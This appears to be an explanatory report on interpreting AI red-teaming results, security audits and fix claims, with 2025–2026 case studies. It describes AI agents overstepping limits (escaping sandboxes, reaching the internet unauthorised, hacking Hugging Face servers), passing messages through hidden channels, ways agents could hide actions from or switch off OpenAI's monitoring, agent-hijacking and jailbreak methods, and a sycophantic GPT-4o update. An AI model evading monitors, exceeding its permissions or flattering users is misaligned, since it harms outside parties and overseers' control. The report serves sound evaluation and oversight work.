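An effort figure also depends on who did the testing and under what conditions. Specialists worked the hours that UK AISI reports. A novice might need weeks to get the same result, while someone who already has a method that works on a similar model might need minutes. The figure is a single observation, and another equally skilled team could have taken two hours or twenty. If the team stops without success, the time it spent is only a lower limit on the time it would have needed.

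Budget matters as well as time, because an attacker who can make more attempts is more likely to succeed at least once. One of OpenAI's tests of Astra accounts for this well. Automated attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and OpenAI plots the result against the number of attempts, counting the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. A single percentage can hide this effect. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, cutting the failure rate by a factor of about 18. But if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts against Astra would still succeed at least once about 88% of the time.

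Testers who know how the defence works can attack one layer at a time, and a developer can help by switching the other layers off. In its own jailbreak tests, reported in the Astra card, OpenAI attacked the model without its production filters. The product should therefore be harder to jailbreak than these results suggest, but the tests did not measure how well the filters work.

OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts exaggerates Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. OpenAI built the set by having attacker models break those earlier models, and it acknowledges that they do badly on prompts selected to defeat them. A fairer comparison would give fresh attackers the same budget against each model.

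### Contracted teams, public contests and automated attackers

A contracted or government red team is usually small and skilled. The developer can brief it in confidence, give it special versions of the model and ask it to concentrate on the worst harms. Its main weaknesses are that a few people with similar training may overlook the same things and that the contract or launch date limits their time.

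A public bounty or contest brings in many more people with more varied ideas, but the organiser can't control how skilled they are or how hard they try. Anthropic's tests of filters against chemical and biological misuse illustrate this. In an invited bounty programme that it reported in early 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened an updated version to the public for a week. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one found a universal jailbreak.

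The total hours were similar, so the different outcomes probably reflect changes to the filters, different participants or luck. The 3,700 hours average about 11 per person, and people competing for a prize have little reason to share what they learn. Hundreds of short, separate attempts are therefore not equivalent to one team working for 3,700 hours, and a developer that reports only the total makes the search look deeper than it was.

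Organisers can also reuse the attacks that contestants find. Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 prompt injection attacks selected from its 2026 contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against a version of Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful outside evidence of improvement, but the contests took place months before Astra's release, so a contestant who could study Astra and adapt might succeed more often.

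An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts at little cost and repeat the same test on the next model. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, an older figure for the expert hours needed to find a jailbreak may no longer reflect the cheapest attack, because anyone with the tool pays mostly for computing power. Developers also use automated attackers, and OpenAI trains its models against one called GPT-Red. This complicates testing because a model may learn to resist GPT-Red without becoming much safer against other attackers. OpenAI therefore generated half of its fixed jailbreak prompts with a different attacker that had not been used to produce training data.

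| | Contracted or government team | Public bounty or contest | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | High, but from few people | Very uneven, with a wide range of ideas | Depends on the method and the model behind it |
| Time and budget | Hours to weeks, set by agreement | Many hours in total, often few per person | Thousands of attempts, limited by computing power |
| Knowledge of the defence | Can be extensive | Usually what a customer could learn | Can include training against the defence |
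| Recent result | Universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours (UK AISI, 2026) | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours (Anthropic, 2025) | Universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems (UK AISI, 2026) |
| Main reason a clean result may mislead | Too little time | The best attackers stayed away or kept their methods secret | The model has learned to resist this attacker |

The results in the table come from different systems and use different definitions of success, so they don't show which approach is strongest. A clean result is most persuasive when several approaches have failed against the same version, because each covers some of the others' weaknesses.

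### What penetration tests and security certificates examine

Protecting the weights is a matter for conventional security work, which has its own kinds of report. In a *penetration test*, hired specialists try to break into an agreed list of systems, usually over one to several weeks. A finding proves there was a way in, but a clean result means only that this team found no way into those systems in that time. Agreements often exclude some systems or methods, such as deceiving staff.

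For a SOC 2 report, a company describes its system and chooses its controls, and an auditor from an accounting firm checks them against general criteria. The criteria always cover security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A company can truthfully say it has a SOC 2 report even if the auditor listed failures or qualified its opinion.

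ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To earn a certificate, a company must identify its security risks, choose controls for them and keep reviewing both. ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies a similar approach to managing AI, including procedures for assessing risks and effects on people. Both certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check each year. Each covers only a stated scope, so a certificate for the service that customers use may leave out the computers on which the company trains its models.

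| Evidence | What the assessor examines | Period covered | AI safety claims it does not touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Whether a team can break into listed systems | The days or weeks of the test | Dangerous abilities, jailbreaks, the model's own behaviour |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of the company's chosen controls | One date | The same, and whether the controls work in practice |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation of those controls | Usually 3 to 12 months | The same, and whether a well-funded attacker could steal the weights |
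| ISO 27001 | The system for managing information security | Three years, with yearly checks | The same as for SOC 2 Type 2 |
| ISO 42001 | The system for managing AI risks | Three years, with yearly checks | Whether a particular model is safe, or whether its test results are correct |

ISO 42001 is the easiest standard to misread, because its title mentions AI. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for assessing the risks of a new model and follows it. But the standard doesn't limit how much a model may help with a weapon or how easy it may be to jailbreak, and the auditor doesn't repeat the company's tests.

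These forms of assessment also developed mainly with human attackers in mind. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges built on software similar to what the company uses to contain and run AI agents. Astra broke 10 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the weaknesses were previously unknown. OpenAI points out that it puts further barriers around this software. Still, a penetration test done a few months earlier, by people without a model as capable as Astra, would give little assurance that the same systems could contain it. Security evidence becomes less reliable as models improve, even if the company's systems stay the same, so readers should compare the date of the test with the date of the strongest model the company has.

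### What common report sentences support

The table gives the strongest conclusion that each sentence supports when it appears without further detail.

| Sentence in a report | Strongest conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| "External experts red-teamed the model." | Outsiders tried to find weaknesses. The sentence gives no result. |
| "No universal jailbreak was found in N hours." | These testers, with this access and version, would have needed more than N hours, if a universal jailbreak exists. |
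| "Testers found a universal jailbreak after N hours." | A similar team could defeat that version in roughly this time, and anyone who obtains the method could do so much faster. |
| "The model refused 99% of adversarial prompts." | The model resists most of these particular prompts. Attackers who adapt may do much better. |
| "The model is more robust than its predecessor." | It did better against the attacks used. The gap may be exaggerated if the testers developed those attacks against the predecessor. |
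| "With safeguards disabled, the model carried out an attack." | The model can do this and sometimes does under the test conditions. The rate in the released product is unknown. |
| "With safeguards disabled, the model did not complete the attack." | The model did not succeed with this budget and these tools. |
| "All reported high-severity jailbreaks have been addressed." | The developer responded to the attacks it knew about. Whether the fixes work requires a retest. |
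| "A penetration test found no critical vulnerabilities." | One team found no critical weakness in the listed systems during the test. |
| "The company has a SOC 2 Type 2 report." | An auditor examined how the company's chosen controls worked over a stated period. Its opinion may include exceptions. |
| "The company is certified to ISO 27001." | Its management of information security meets the standard within the certificate's scope. |
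| "The company is certified to ISO 42001." | It has a system for managing AI risks that meets the standard. The certificate is not evidence that any particular model is safe. |

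## Reading findings whose fixes are partial, deferred or unverified

A developer that receives ten findings a week before launch will rarely fix them all in time. It may fix some, put a filter in front of others and leave the rest for a later version. In the system card, it can summarize all of this as "we addressed the issues raised". To judge the remaining risk, a reader needs to know what the developer did about each finding and who checked the work.

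### A scale of fix status

| Status | What it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The finder retested the fix | The original attack and the variants tried no longer work on that version | Variants that nobody tried, and later versions |
| The developer retested the fix | The same, if the developer tried as hard as the finder would have | Whether it did, and whether it would have published a failure |
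| The developer reports a fix that no outsider has checked | The developer knows about the fault and states that it acted | Whether the fix works |
| Another safeguard reduces the risk | An attacker now has to defeat that safeguard too | The fault itself, which matters again if the safeguard fails |
| The developer deferred the fix to a date | The fault is open until then | Whether the developer will keep to the date, and what protects people meanwhile |
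| The developer accepted the risk | The fault is open and will probably stay open | Whether the reasons are good |
| The developer disputes the finding | The two sides disagree about whether the fault exists or how serious it is | Who is right, until someone else tries to reproduce it |
| The published version redacts the finding | Very little | Possibly everything, including whether the developer fixed it |

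The table lists the statuses roughly from most to least reassuring. Redaction doesn't really fit in that order, because a redacted finding may also have any of the other statuses.

The finder's own retest comes first because the finder knows how the attack worked and which changes to it nearly worked. A developer's retest can be thorough too. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company strengthened the closed environments where it trains and tests models, then used its strongest models to attack them. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Publishing failures like these gives readers some reason to trust a developer's retests, but OpenAI still decided what to attack, when to stop and how much to publish.

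Saying that another safeguard reduces the risk can be a good answer to one finding, but it is a poor answer to ten if they all depend on the same safeguard, because anyone who defeats it reopens all ten. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, and found only three partial vulnerabilities. According to VentureBeat, FAR.AI still warned that the product's protection relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure.

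### Why a patch for one example may leave the weakness

Assessors usually report examples, such as a series of prompts that got a particular answer. The developer can either block that series or find out why it worked and remove the cause. Blocking is quicker, and in the last week before a launch there may be no time for anything else.

Suppose a tester gets forbidden instructions out of a model by splitting the request across spreadsheet cells. The developer trains its filter on the tester's spreadsheets, which stops the attack. If the attack worked because the filter reads each cell separately, the same request split across presentation slides may still get through. The developer could still honestly report a fix, because a retest with the original spreadsheets would pass.

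A useful retest therefore includes variants the developer has not seen. If 20 fresh variants all fail, the formula for clean runs gives an upper bound of about 14% on the share of such variants that still work, provided the 20 are a fair sample. That bound is weak, but retesting only the original example gives no bound on variants.

Developers don't expect to fix some kinds of attack completely. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* reports that OpenAI expects prompt injection to remain a long-term problem that nobody fully solves, much like scams aimed at people. For such problems, "fixed" can describe only particular attacks. A report that lists only fixed examples omits the remaining risk, which the developer has to reduce or accept.

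A fix can also stop working if the developer retrains the model or loosens a filter, and the developer may not notice that the fault has returned. A fix status therefore means little without the version and date it refers to.

### OpenAI's internal monitoring, 2026

OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally for signs of misalignment. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test of this monitoring that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research tried to find out how much agent activity the system covered and whether an agent could disable or subvert it. They could read OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's prompts and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

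CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor. Another could in principle have let OpenAI's Codex agents bypass their restrictions and do anything the person running them could do. Two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. METR also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring.

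OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood published their summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. According to CNA, they had not verified the fixes. These findings are "reported fixed, unchecked" on the scale above.

OpenAI's statement covers only vulnerabilities that affected production safeguards, so readers can't tell from it whether the 61-page internal report listed others or what happened to them. Between 6% and 25% of the traffic was also not eligible for monitoring, and closing that gap requires extending the monitoring system rather than patching it. OpenAI was extending it during the exercise, but Rein and Kaufman assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July and did not evaluate the changes.

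The statement may well be true. OpenAI had the full report and knew which code to change, and a setting that turns monitoring off is much easier to repair than a model's behavior. Someone with the same access could probably confirm these repairs in far less than the three weeks it took to find the faults.

Readers can't tell what the public summary omits. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and CNA reports that the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) were clearer in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their report on the Hugging Face incident that August. They state at the top that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That statement lets a reader rely on the conclusions without knowing what OpenAI removed. Apollo Research's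 later agreement with OpenAI has a similar provision. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

### ChatGPT agent, 2025

In 2025 two government bodies tested ChatGPT agent for different faults, and the outside evidence that the fixes worked is much better for one set of fixes than for the other. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the main public account of both tests. The assessors' own statements add little, because UK AISI and NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, each refer readers to the companies' posts for the details.

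CAISI looked for security holes, first through early access to the product and later by attacking the released version. In July it found two new vulnerabilities that could, under certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the two vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an *agent hijacking* attack, in which planted text overrides the agent's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

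That first impression could easily have been reported as "another safeguard reduces the risk", which would have been wrong. CAISI discovered the error only because its staff kept working on vulnerabilities they had reason to dismiss.

OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report. Its post does not mention a retest by CAISI, so this is another reported fix with no public record of an outside check. One failed attempt after the patch would have shown very little, because an attack that works half the time would often fail even if nothing had changed. Five failures in a row would be stronger evidence, since they would happen only about 3% of the time without a change. But if the patch had only cut the success rate to 5%, a tester would need about 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. Agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection,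 also remains an open class of attack after the two software vulnerabilities are fixed.

From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. The teams met roughly once a week until the products came out in July and August. OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards and its monitoring models' chain of thought. It also switched off individual protections so that the institute could test the others separately.

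The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to each outcome or how many were still open at launch. It writes that it "triaged" the reports, which means it sorted them by urgency, not necessarily that it fixed them all.

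UK AISI, which found the weaknesses, attacked the system repeatedly, so this is much better evidence than CAISI's single round. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considers the full moderation system substantially stronger than before, but the institute could still find universal attacks towards the end. These attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while the testers were developing them. OpenAI reasons that its usage monitoring would probably flag a real attacker who did the same, and that a ban would eventually follow. This argument relies on account bans to reduce the remaining weakness, but the testing did not cover bans because OpenAI had disabled them so that the testers could work. The argument is plausible for one attacker with one account, but less convincing for a group that spreads its attempts over many accounts or for someone who gets a finished method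 from another person.

### The outside review of the gpt-oss study, 2025

In its outside review of OpenAI's attempts to retrain gpt-oss for misuse, METR (2025) made 17 recommendations for improving the study rather than listing faults, and classed six of them as high-urgency. It counted what OpenAI did as follows.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | High-urgency, implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
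| Drawing out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI reports adopting nine, which leaves eight declined. The difference may come from the high-urgency request for clear criteria for rating a model "High" in capability. METR classes that request as partly addressed, and the totals agree if OpenAI counted it as adopted.

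OpenAI first answered that request by saying it decides through a holistic process that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. METR raised the matter again after seeing the published study, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them. Outsiders can therefore check whether OpenAI ran better experiments, but not whether it judged the results by a standard set beforehand.

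The adoption rate of eight or nine out of 17 excludes slower fixes, because OpenAI's guidelines admitted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had included mitigations, but the final version did not. METR judged implementation by reading the published study and did not rerun the experiments. Partial implementation sometimes counted, as when METR asked for graphs of how biology and cyber scores rise with computing power and OpenAI provided them for one test.

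The count by urgency is more informative than the overall count of 9 of 17, which doesn't show that the nine included the changes most likely to affect the conclusion. One of these concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so the "High" rating might have depended on it. OpenAI corrected the early version, which overestimated performance, and reran all the models. It also added protocols with deliberate errors to the retraining data, so that its imitation attacker would be trained to spot them.

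METR wrote all this under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. OpenAI asked METR to remove one thing, a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version. METR says it did not change its conclusions.

### Estimating how many faults remain

None of the three cases includes an estimate of the faults that nobody found. A reader can sometimes make a rough estimate when two teams have tested the same system separately. The numbers in this example are invented.

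Team A reports 12 faults and Team B reports 10. Six appear on both lists, so 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 faults are known. Ecologists count wild animals from this kind of overlap. They mark the animals in one catch and see how many marked ones turn up in a second, and they call the method *capture–recapture*. Here, Team B found 6 of Team A's 12 faults, or half. If Team B finds half of all faults, its 10 are half of the total:

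12 × 10 / 6 = 20

A standard correction for small samples gives (13 × 11) / 7 − 1, or about 19.4. On these estimates, three or four faults remain unfound.

Now suppose outsiders have retested the fixes for seven of the known faults, and the developer reports fixing another five, has deferred three and has accepted one as a risk. Suppose also that one in five unverified fixes fails.

| Status | Faults | Expected to be open |
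|---|---|---|
| Outsiders retested the fix | 7 | 0 |
| Reported fixed, unchecked | 5 | 1 |
| Deferred | 3 | 3 |
| Accepted | 1 | 1 |
| Not found | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Total | 19–20 | 8–9 |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had fixed 12 of 16 reported faults, but a reader who did the calculation would expect eight or nine faults to be open at launch, five of them known.

The estimate is imprecise even when its assumptions hold. With counts this small, a rough 95% interval for the total runs from the 16 faults already known to about 25, so anywhere from zero to about nine faults may remain unfound.

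The method also assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose the system has eight easy faults and 30 hard ones. Each team finds seven of the easy ones, six of them the same. Team A also finds five hard faults, and Team B finds three different ones. The teams again report 12 and 10 faults with 6 in common, but 22 remain unfound, not the three or four the method estimates. Because hard faults rarely appear on either list, the overlap reflects how thoroughly the teams covered the easy ones. This error is likely in AI testing, since two teams with a week each will both start with well-known attacks.

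The teams also have to work independently. The estimate will be too low if Team B has read Team A's report or both teams use the same automated attacker, because their findings will overlap too much. Sending the teams to different parts of the product, or repairing Team A's faults before Team B arrives, will reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Someone must also decide when two reports describe the same fault. If closer reading showed that two of the six matches were different faults with similar symptoms, the number of known faults would rise to 18 and the simple estimate to 30.

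The assumed failure rate implies an average of one open fault among the five unverified fixes, but the likely outcomes depend on whether the fixes fail independently. If they do, the chance that all five hold is only about one in three. If all five depend on the same new filter, they will tend to hold or fail together, and an average of one describes neither outcome well. A count also treats every fault alike, although one of the three deferred faults might matter more than the other 15 known faults together.

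For these reasons the result is best read as a minimum. It is still useful because it estimates the number of undiscovered faults, which a list of fixed faults leaves out. A developer can produce it cheaply by having two teams test the same version and comparing their lists.

### Open findings in cloud security and financial audit

FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving the cloud services that federal agencies buy, has a well-developed system for handling unfixed findings. Its older rules, set out in *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, required providers to fix critical and high risks within 30 days of discovery, moderate risks within 90 and low risks within 180. FedRAMP would not certify a service with an open high risk.

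The rules on status are at least as useful to a reader of AI reports as the deadlines. A provider had to keep a fault on the open list if it could not repair it, either because the repair would stop the service from working or because another company had yet to issue a patch. A provider that considered a finding mistaken could not delete it unless the outside assessor confirmed the mistake or the agency approved the claim. When a provider fixed something after the assessor had delivered its report, the item moved to the closed list, and the assessor checked the repair at the next annual assessment. A reported fix could therefore go unverified for months, but the check was scheduled.

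FedRAMP marked those rules as legacy material in June 2026. Their replacement, in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), became mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027. FedRAMP (2026) made it mandatory to match a new directive from CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The time allowed now depends on how much harm a fault could do to an agency, whether an attacker could reach it from the internet, and how easily someone could exploit it. For services in the strictest class, the timeframes are:

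| Potential harm (5 is the highest) | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| 4 | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| 3 | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| 2 | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

These timeframes are recommendations, but providers are required to track and respond to every fault. A provider can meet the timeframes without removing a fault if it reduces the potential harm enough to lower the rating. FedRAMP therefore distinguishes mitigation, which reduces the risk, from remediation, which eliminates the fault, and notes that a fully mitigated vulnerability still exists. FedRAMP (2026) also defines an "accepted vulnerability" as one that the provider does not intend to mitigate fully. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) recommends that agencies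 with little time normally review only overdue and accepted vulnerabilities with a harm rating above 2.

Only part of this carries over to AI. Timeframes of hours or days make sense only if the provider knows how to repair the fault, which is usually true of a software bug such as the ones CAISI found. Retraining a model to remove an unwanted behavior can take weeks and may not work. A developer could still promise to reduce the risk by a certain date, for example by withdrawing a tool, without setting a date for the full repair.

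When a problem remains unresolved, financial auditors base their opinion on whether it is an error in the accounts or a lack of evidence, and whether it affects one area or the accounts as a whole.

| | Serious but confined | Serious and widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

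In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a named matter and explains the exception. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts are wrong as a whole. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion. Auditors also collect written statements from managers, but international auditing standards do not treat these statements alone as sufficient evidence.

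By that convention, OpenAI's message that it had patched its monitoring system is a statement from management. METR and Redwood, much as an auditor would, reported it and said they had not verified it. UK AISI had a harder problem with GPT-5.5. Transformer reported that the institute could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards. Almost all the evidence on whether the launched safeguards work is therefore missing, and the closest audit equivalent is a disclaimer of opinion. Readers who treated the institute's work as a pass with reservations gave the launched product too much credit.

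### From status to release decision

A release decision should depend on the status of each finding that could lead to severe harm. The number of open findings isn't enough to decide, because one fault that helps people make weapons matters more than 20 that make a model rude.

An ordinary release is reasonable when an outsider has retested the fix for every severe fault, using the version customers will get, and the remaining faults would do limited damage. If a severe fault remains but people can reach it only through certain features, the developer can withhold those features or limit them to vetted customers. Someone then has to test whether people can get around the restriction, as with any other safeguard.

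A developer can also release the model on condition of repairing the fault by a set date, if the fault would do only modest harm until then. A useful condition specifies the fault, the repair, the date, who will check the repair and what the developer will switch off if the repair is late. Without a consequence for lateness, the condition is only a statement of intent. The remaining choice is to delay release when a severe fault has no tested safeguard and either any user could trigger it or the model could trigger it unprompted.

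Developers have fewer ways to fix open-weight models after release. OpenAI could not patch or recall copies of gpt-oss once people had downloaded them, so it could not have relied on a deferred fix. This is a good reason for having reviewed the model before release, and it makes the 14-day limit on recommendations harder to defend.

OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after rating the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. Only a small group of testers was to get its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This is a sensible way to reduce the risk that a stranger uses Astra to attack someone, but it does less about the attacks on outside software that UK AISI had seen Astra make without being asked. OpenAI relied on its classifiers and monitor to address those. The approved testers may be the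 most exposed to this problem, because they use the model for the kind of work in which UK AISI saw it, presumably with looser filters. OpenAI also announced plans to widen access and relax the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Each step removes some of the protection on which the original release decision relied, so each needs its own test.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October 2026 but shelved it in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Vetting customers would have been a poor fix, because a model can exceed its instructions even when the user is honest.

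OpenAI based the decision on its internal tests. The decision is evidence that the company will sometimes act on a bad result even when doing so considerably harms its own interests, which counts in its favour. But outsiders have no assessor's report showing how often the model went out of scope, or how low that rate had to be for OpenAI to release it. Readers of the card for the model's successor, GPT-6.2, should look for its results on the same tests and for any sign that someone outside the company repeated them.

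## How pre-release reports compare with what happened later

A model's behavior after testing is the best available check on the tests. When something goes wrong later, it may be that nobody tested for that fault, that the harm came before any report was due, that the test measured the wrong thing, or that the company was warned and went ahead anyway. The cause matters because longer testing doesn't help if a company overrules its testers.

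### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff saw that something was wrong, and the next day they began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a sycophantic model update. Automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but a model can also flatter people who mean no harm. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model, thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned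 about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no test for it in its launch process. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The missing test was a gap in scope, but the customer trial was also flawed in its method. It relied on signs of approval such as thumbs-up ratings, which a model can earn by telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI had also just added the same kind of rating to the model's training, so the trial shared the bias that had probably helped cause the problem and was unlikely to reveal it.

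That left the testers' unease as the only evidence against the launch, and OpenAI overrode it. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, because expert testers may well feel that something is off about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI has not published how often this happens. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches on qualitative signs even when the numbers look good.

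OpenAI's account mentions no outside assessor of this update. The company used external red-teamers for frontier models and risky new products, and probably would not have counted a personality change as either. An outside assessor given the usual task of testing whether the model would help with weapons or cyberattacks would probably have missed the flattery too.

### Harm before release: the attack on Hugging Face

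OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the harm came from its release. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never planned to release caused harm during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI was running the test on several models with reduced safeguards when agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

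Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) described the research model in a 28 July update as a prototype it had never intended for the public. A model like that has no launch date, so nobody has to write a system card for it or invite an assessor to test it before launch. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

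| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents through an unauthorised channel |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal software service. On the same day, METR publishes its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
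| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. It then repairs the service and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connects to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

More than six weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the attack. In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed the message board that the agents were using and some of the forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The failure was therefore partly in OpenAI's decisions, and no report on a finished product would have corrected it.

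Axios notes that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed similar accidents in which their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes an exercise at Irregular, the security firm that tests models for OpenAI, in which OpenAI's models hacked a real website with the same name as the exercise's invented company. OpenAI called the internet access a mistake. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the test environments had internet access to make them realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

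In all these cases, the damage happened during the kind of testing that a pre-release report describes. Developers switch safeguards off to measure a model's full ability, so a model can be at its most dangerous before any customer has it. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to attack infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. If that figure is right, a report could have accurately called the public product much safer and still not have protected Hugging Face. The figure is OpenAI's own, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would have prevented the attack.

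### What an earlier assessment would cover

To help, an assessment would have needed to examine the company's internal use of AI during training. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three subjects. Assessors would analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be hiding evidence of something worse. They would judge whether internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. They would also estimate how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

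After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had then reinforced this behaviour. An assessor who looked at the same records in June could have seen the increase if the monitoring in use then could detect it. OpenAI had improved its monitor with hindsight before running the review.

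The test itself also needed checking. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. An assessor could have identified the suspicious ones from a list of past scores, without using a model.

On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, but people made the wrong decision about its alert. An assessor could ask in advance who can stop a test, which alerts require staff to stop one, and whether the person on call would know about a similar event from a month earlier. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring examined related questions, but it did not begin until 21 July.

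Outside assessors might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff saw some of the evidence and misjudged it, and METR's staff might have done the same. But outsiders have less reason to protect the schedule, and their main task would have been to review incidents from different teams together. That work has to start before a launch, which is one reason the developers' pledges that autumn to give assessors access during training were relevant.

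### How outsiders investigated the attack

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate. They planned two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days there between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

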